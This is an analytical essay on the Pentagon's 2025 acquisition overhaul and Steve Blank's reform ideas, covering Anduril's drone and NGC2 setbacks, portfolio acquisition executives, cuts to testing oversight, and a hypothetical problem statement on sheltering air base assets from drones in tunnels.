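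Other Anduril products have done worse. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* (November 2025) described two Altius drones that crashed in Air Force tests that month, one after falling 8,000 feet. Anduril had called the Altius battle-ready and sent hundreds of systems to Ukraine. Its Ghost reconnaissance drone had struggled there with Russian jamming early in the war, which frustrated Ukrainian soldiers. The Wall Street Journal, as summarized in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, reported that more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice stopped automatically in May 2025 because they failed to execute commands.

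Anduril replied that these were isolated cases among hundreds of tests, that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, and that an updated Ghost had fixed the earlier problems. Blank's method should also produce test crashes, since a company that never fails in testing is probably testing too late. But this doesn't excuse the Ghost's problems in Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on it in a war. The Altius's failure rate would be the useful number, but it remains unknown because Reuters could not determine how many flights had failed.

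NGC2 also had problems. In September 2025 the chief technology officer in the Army's information office warned in a memo that an early version had critical deficiencies in basic security controls. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) made the memo widely known. Anduril called the memo out of date, and the Army told Pomerleau that it had dealt with several of the risks (*Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). By August 2026 Army leaders were saying, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, which is difficult to reconcile with the memo.

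Outsiders may find it harder to check such claims in future. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports GAO's finding that, after cuts to the testing workforce, weapons are reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. This applies to old and new contractors alike but is a particular problem for companies with short track records.

### Would the new primes behave better?

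Blank accuses the primes of selling the first system cheaply and making their money later. Panter expects Anduril and its rivals to do much the same. He argues that cheap drones bring in lasting revenue only if a war keeps using them up, and that sales will dry up once the military has filled its warehouses. But a swarm of drones needs software to coordinate it, so a company could sell the drones at little or no profit and then charge for licenses and updates indefinitely. Since the military cannot run dozens of competing command systems, he predicts "six or seven primes" in place of today's five.

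The two business models still differ because, in Blank's account, a prime profits when changes are slow and expensive, whereas a company that earns its money from software licenses has a reason to keep updating its product. The Pentagon could get up-to-date weapons and still depend on one supplier.

The Army seems to be taking that risk with Lattice. Lockheed Martin, which had led a parallel version of NGC2 in one division, will now help install Anduril's data layer there. This roughly reverses the arrangement Blank proposed, in which the prime integrates and the startup supplies the parts. Companies can still compete to supply applications, and Axios counts more than 40 from over 60 vendors on the network. But the network is built around Lattice, so replacing Lattice could mean reworking many of those applications.

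The Air Force has protected itself better by buying the software that flies its new uncrewed jets separately from the aircraft. It gave contracts for that software to six companies, including Anduril, three established contractors and the startup Shield AI. If one company's software performs poorly or rises in price, the Air Force should be able to switch to another's.

Responsible Statecraft's *New monopoly?* makes a more political objection. Shortly before Trump returned to office in January 2025, it criticized plans by Anduril and Palantir to form a consortium to bid jointly for contracts, reportedly with SpaceX, OpenAI and others. It called this collusion. That charge goes further than its evidence, since companies can bid together openly to combine different skills. It makes a better point about investors. Peter Thiel has funded several of these companies, especially through Founders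 Fund, where Stephens is a partner. Thiel also financed J.D. Vance's Senate campaign, and several of his associates received posts in the administration.

The closeness has continued. Aboulafia (2026) writes in *April 2026 Letter* that during the war with Iran, Trump praised Palantir's "war fighting capabilities" in a social media post that included its stock ticker.

None of this shows that connections won a particular contract. The Army spent months trying out both Anduril's and Lockheed's versions of NGC2 before choosing a data layer, although officials had described the companies' work as complementary rather than competitive. Blank could also answer that the primes have lobbied for decades. But he complained that suppliers shape the rules under which the Pentagon buys from them, and replacing the suppliers doesn't remove that problem.

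### Private money and mass production

Investors have put far more into these companies than the Pentagon has so far ordered from them. FitzGerald reports that the 100 leading startups have raised over $118 billion in total, about 27 times the value of the government awards they won in 2025. Palantir's market value exceeds $400 billion, more than Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics combined, though Palantir also has many civilian customers.

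He sees two separate markets. A few companies have production contracts and steady revenue, while most depend on prototypes and pilots and may run out of money. He expects mergers and acquisitions to follow, which would leave fewer, larger firms, as Panter predicts.

The Pentagon might not have to bear the risk that a new contractor fails. *Venture Capital and National Security* (Hoover Institution, November 2026), by Dan Berkenstock and Maggie Gray, describes startups as a privately financed reserve that can design and field systems at commercial speed, with investors carrying much of the early cost and risk. If a startup fails before the Pentagon orders anything, its investors take most of the loss.

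This is a good argument for venture capital, but it only partly fits Blank's proposals, because government loans and guaranteed production contracts would move some of the risk back to taxpayers. Anduril has already received public support in the form of a $310 million grant from JobsOhio, the state's economic development corporation, according to *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (Shillcock, 2026). Venture funds also usually have to return money to their investors within about ten years, as Norman explains, so they may leave if large orders don't arrive.

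Norman thinks the Pentagon has largely solved the problem of getting startups going, but that their ability to scale is unproven. Anduril is trying to scale with Arsenal-1, a $1 billion factory in Ohio that is planned to cover five million square feet. Stassis (2026) reports in *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* that the factory finished its first aircraft on July 27, 2026, four months after production began and in the month Anduril had originally planned to begin it.

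One aircraft doesn't establish a production rate, however. Anduril had said in June that its line could deliver up to 150 a year. The Air Force wants 500 of its first uncrewed wingmen by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). At its stated capacity, Anduril could build that many in under four years, so the Air Force will find out fairly soon whether the claim is true. An agreement also requires the company to expand production of its Barracuda-500 missile, as Singsit reported in July in *Anduril ramp up Barracuda-500 production for US DoW* (2026).

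Blank wrote in 2024 that new suppliers "almost always underestimate the difficulty and complexity of a task". In October 2026, Anduril and the White House announced Arsenal-2, a shipyard in Maryland that will help build attack submarines (Harper (2026), in *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard*). This will be much harder for Anduril than making drones. Submarines take many years to build and decades to support, and Blank's plan would have left that kind of work to the established primes.

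## The 2025 acquisition overhaul and Blank's objection to it

On November 7, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul that adopted much of what Blank had been asking for. The U.S. Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* lists three memorandums, covering acquisition, joint requirements and arms sales to allies. The department's longer *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* contains its plans. Blank called the overhaul "big, bold and brave", but by January he was warning that it could deliver the wrong weapons sooner.

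### What changed

The biggest change is that the Pentagon now puts one official, a Portfolio Acquisition Executive (PAE), in charge of a group of related programs from the initial need through maintenance, instead of splitting each program among separate offices. PAEs can trade cost, schedule and performance against one another. They serve four years, with a possible two-year extension, whereas program managers often left after two or three. Blank expected the Army to fold 12 program offices into six portfolios.

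Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs) have to look first for a commercial product, then for one they can modify, and order a new design only as a last resort. The Pentagon also told officials to use Other Transaction Authority (OTA) agreements for prototypes and the production that follows, wherever that serves troops and taxpayers.

The 2025 acquisition strategy calls for buying weapons that arrive sooner "even when they do not meet every requirement". By Blank's account, each version of a weapon needs only a date for first fielding, a maximum unit cost and a minimum standard of effectiveness. The portfolio acquisition executive (PAE) can trade away almost everything else. If a drone meets the minimum but flies for less time than the Army hoped, the Army can field it now and put a better battery in the next version.

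Blank overstated another rule, which he described as requiring at least two qualified suppliers for each critical program through initial production. Inside Government Contracts' *From DAS to WAS* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the rule as covering "critical program content", so the second supplier might make only a component. The service's top acquisition official can also waive the rule, according to The Aerospace Corporation (2026).

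Hegseth had abolished JCIDS, the Joint Staff's process for approving requirements, earlier in 2025. The council of senior officers remains, but it now identifies problems that the services share instead of validating their documents. A new board connects those priorities to funding, including a reserve for fielding promising technology quickly. The Pentagon still has a joint requirements process, though. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) advertised training in JCIDS's replacement, the Joint Force Requirements Process.

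In December 2025 Congress passed its annual defense authorization act. Blank (2025), in *The Department of War Directory*, wrote that the act had made the changes law with bipartisan support. He didn't separate what Congress enacted from what still rested on Hegseth's memorandums, which a later secretary can withdraw, unlike a law. An authorization act also doesn't provide any money.

### What is left of McNamara's system

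Blank opened his November article by saying that the Pentagon had killed "the last vestiges" of McNamara's planning and budgeting system. That is wrong, because PPBE is the direct descendant of McNamara's system and the Pentagon plans to reform it, not abolish it. In the strategy, the Pentagon promised to pursue those recommendations of the Commission on PPBE Reform that make funding more flexible, starting with an implementation plan. Hegseth did abolish JCIDS, but that system dates only from 2003.

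In *Acquisition Transformation* (2025), Elaine McCusker, a former acting Pentagon comptroller, and John Ferrari, who once directed program analysis for the Army, described how much of the old budget structure remained. The budget still had thousands of lines, each tied to a particular platform or project, and thresholds of $10 million and $20 million still restricted how officials could move money between them. In June 2026 GAO found that the process still made officials secure long-term funding before they knew what the military needed. A startup that waited 23 months for a budget line under the old system would probably wait about as long now, unless a PAE had money to spare or the new reserve paid.

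McCusker and Ferrari would give each portfolio a single budget line covering research, procurement and maintenance. Its manager could move up to 5 percent of the money within the portfolio. For a $2 billion portfolio, that would be $100 million, at least five times the current thresholds. In return, Congress would get live data on spending and regular reports on how fast weapons reached troops, what they cost and how well they worked.

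They consider Congress's agreement essential and warned that the overhaul could fail without support from the members who control appropriations. Blank was less concerned. He told The Cipher Brief that a normal administration would wait for Congress to approve, that this one often hadn't, and that in this case "it might actually be good for the country". In a summary of its PPBE plans, the Pentagon promises to let managers move money "without congressional approval".

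McCusker and Ferrari have the better argument, because a PAE can reorganize an office without Congress but cannot spend money that Congress has appropriated for something else. The Pentagon had also recently restricted its staff's contact with Congress, which McCusker and Ferrari thought was the opposite of building trust.

### "I need drones"

Blank was enthusiastic in his November article, but he saw an "achilles heel" in the services' plan to keep starting with requirements. He developed this point in his January 2026 essay on making the wrong things go faster.

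Blank compared the overhaul to a private equity firm reorganizing a company. He wrote that many PAEs hold monthly reviews to decide which programs to start, expand or stop. He liked these reviews, especially the chance to kill bad programs early, but he worried that reviewers would begin with prototypes and ask whether the technology works and whether troops want it. A prototype can pass both tests and still solve a minor problem. A list of features from headquarters has the same weakness, as does a request like "I need drones", which names a product but not its purpose.

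He would begin every program with a ten-line summary of a problem, much like the form Newell's Rapid Equipping Force used. Blank credited Newell with reminding him of the danger for years. The summary answers four questions:

- What is the specific challenge?
- Why can't the military solve it now?
- What would it take to solve it?
- How will the solution get funded and deployed in the field?

The last question is especially useful for startups. It forces somebody to look for lasting money before the prototype exists.

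Officials would then compare the summaries, merge those that describe the same problem in different words, and check whether some are symptoms of a larger one. Next, teams would investigate both the problem and the possible technology, revising their ideas as they learned. In Blank's method, that means talking to the people who have the problem. Teams would then define a "minimum deployable product", the simplest version that troops could use in the field. Unlike a minimum viable product, which only has to teach its makers something, it also has to meet minimum standards of security, policy and reliability. The team also has to know how long deployment will take, who will pay for larger numbers and whose agreement it needs.

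The Pentagon has partly anticipated this. In the strategy, it promised to show companies "operational problems and kill chain gaps" and let them demonstrate solutions, rather than require them to match a fixed list of features. (A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it.) But officials would still have to choose the right problem, which is the step Blank wants to improve, and if they look for gaps in kill chains, they will mostly find reasons to buy weapons and sensors.

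The commercial-first rule that Blank praised could make this worse. A PAE who starts by asking what is on the market will hear from companies with products to sell. The Pentagon also wants to replace its "analysis of alternatives", a study done before a program starts, with experiments and demonstrations of existing or emerging technology. Demonstrations can only compare things that somebody has offered to build, while the study, though slow, let officials ask whether they needed a different kind of solution.

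### Protecting an airfield from drones

Blank gave his best example in *Nowhere Is Safe* in April 2026, when he complained that the United States was spending tens of billions of dollars on shooting down drones but not on learning how to put valuable equipment out of their reach. He didn't apply the ten-line form there, but his argument fits it well.

Suppose an air base asks for missiles to shoot down drones. The problem is that its aircraft, fuel, ammunition and command posts sit in the open, where cheap drones can destroy them. In the 2026 war, Iran destroyed an American radar plane and several tanker aircraft this way.

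The military can't solve the problem now because it built its air defenses to stop tens or hundreds of aircraft and missiles, not thousands of drones. After bombing Iraq's aircraft shelters in the 1991 Gulf War, the Air Force also decided that shelters weren't worth building. It planned to disperse its aircraft to remote sites instead, but drones can find them there too.

Blank sees a gap between nets, which Ukraine has hung over about 500 miles of road, and Cold War bunkers, which take years to build. He suggests filling it by burying prefabricated tunnel sections, perhaps 100 meters in a day, or by boring 12-foot-wide tunnels 30 feet underground at around 100 meters a week. He hopes these rates are possible, but no one has achieved them at a military base.

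His answer on funding is the weakest. He wants every weapon's budget to include protection, but he doesn't say which office would pay for tunnels. Tunnels would probably count as military construction, which Congress funds separately from weapons, so even a PAE who liked the idea might not be able to buy them.

Now suppose an Army unit has asked for lasers to defend a fuel depot. The two requests are for very different equipment and might go to different portfolios, but as problem statements they are nearly the same. Both units want to protect things that an enemy can easily find, and shooting at drones is only one way to do that.

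Talking to people at the base would then show that tunnels solve only part of the problem. A 12-foot tunnel could hold fuel lines, ammunition, spare parts and command posts, but not the tankers and radar planes, which have wingspans of 130 feet or more. Those planes would still need large shelters, dispersal or the missiles the base first asked for. A sensible minimum deployable product might be one buried section at one base, which crews would use every day to store ammunition while testers flew drones at it.

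Blank's evidence for tunnels comes from Gaza, where he says Israel had destroyed only about 40 percent of the tunnels there after two and a half years, despite controlling the air and the ground. This suggests that tunnels are hard to destroy, but not that an air base could operate from them. His post doesn't estimate their cost, so readers can't tell from it whether tunnels would be a better buy than missiles. The example is still a good reason to ask that question before ordering thousands of missiles.

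The tunnel example also shows a difficulty with the overhaul's preference for commercial products. Blank noted that the commercial tunneling industry isn't thinking about this kind of military work. A PAE who looked for a commercial product first would find many counter-drone systems but probably no tunnels.

His method also has a drawback, which is that it adds a phase to the start of every program. JCIDS was also meant to make officials think before they bought, and it became one of the delays reformers complain about. Ten lines is a good length, and the small Rapid Equipping Force kept to it, but nobody knows whether the whole Pentagon could. Blank also has an interest in the method's adoption, because he teaches and consults on methods like it.

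### Who will carry it out?

McNally and Gansberger (2026), in *To Implement Acquisition Transformation, Empower Military Mavericks*, argue that the Pentagon has had the legal authority for a decade to buy commercial technology quickly, but not enough people who know how to use it. DIU has run hundreds of fast competitions using OTA agreements since 2016. Small groups of service members did this work, but their knowledge never spread widely through the services, and many of them damaged their careers by working at DIU.

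They would turn DIU into something like the weapons schools that the Navy and Air Force run for their best aviators. DIU would choose promising people, train them rigorously, give them a credential that helps them get promoted, and send them back to teach others. This would suit Blank's plan well, since somebody has to write the ten lines and check whether they are true. Without such people, a PAE with broad new powers could easily keep using the old contracts.

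Blank also thought retraining was essential. He welcomed Hegseth's order to turn the Defense Acquisition University into a "Warfighting Acquisition University" that teaches through real problems. He offered his Stanford center's help.

The Pentagon was losing staff as it took on this work. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that the Pentagon cut its civilian workforce by about 10 percent in 2025, or more than 78,000 people, without consistently analyzing the effects. That figure covers many kinds of jobs, so it doesn't show how badly the cuts hurt acquisition.

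### Testing and prices

Fielding a "good enough" weapon makes sense only if someone checks that it is good enough. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does this independently for the Pentagon. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that Hegseth cut nearly 100 of the office's civilian posts in 2025. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of the fast five-year acquisition route, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts, as Scanlon reported.

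Staff at the office told GAO (2026) that the services might use the fast route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests, though GAO did not say that any service had done so. The Pentagon's answer in the strategy is to have fewer people overseeing tests, more people running them, and better test ranges. More testers would help, but a service that has promised to field a weapon by a certain date has a reason to judge its own tests generously.

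Oversight of AI looks thin too. The office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

The plans for controlling prices are also risky. The Truth in Negotiations Act requires contractors to give the government accurate cost data when they negotiate large contracts without enough competition. The Pentagon wants to apply the law less often, arguing that competition will keep prices down. But the law already exempts contracts with enough competition, so relaxing it matters most when there is only one serious bidder. If the new rules attract more bidders, the Pentagon will need the data less often anyway. It would be safer to keep requiring the data until that happens, particularly since officials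 can waive the two-supplier rule.

### The first thirteen months

In The Cipher Brief, Blank predicted "six months or a year of chaos and confusion" because thousands of people would have to learn a new way of working and some would resist losing authority. The reorganization has already taken longer. When GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* appeared on December 3, 2026, the services were still finalizing their new policies. The Army had shifted some power in July 2026 by letting PAEs decide when equipment is ready to release to troops (Edwards, 2026, *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy*).

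GAO compared each service's plans with how leading companies develop products. The plans gave users and other interested groups a say in portfolio managers' decisions, but they did not fully provide for iterative development or give managers enough power to make trade-offs. Iterative development and the power to make trade-offs were two of the changes Blank had praised most, and in November 2025 he had written about both as if they were already in force.

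He also predicted that the primes would "double and triple down" on lobbying to reverse the overhaul, but that venture capital and private equity firms would now have as much money to defend it. He thought this money could also protect the overhaul from a future administration. It is odd for Blank to count on this, given his complaints about the primes' lobbying.

The obstacles GAO identified were inside the Pentagon. Some people in the services hesitated to give portfolio managers full authority, and the services struggled to combine their long-separate processes for requirements, money and acquisition. AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026) also blames internal incentives that favor continuity over experiment. This fits Blank's prediction about staff resistance better than his prediction about lobbyists, although GAO studied the services' plans, not the primes' influence on Congress.

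It is too early to know whether the overhaul will deliver weapons sooner. In July 2026 GAO reported that most of the programs it reviewed had not yet fully adopted the idea of a minimum viable product, and that some on the fast route were ending without anything troops could use. Most of those programs began before the overhaul, so their results are weak evidence of its effects. The services have until about November 2027 to move all their major acquisition work into the new portfolios.
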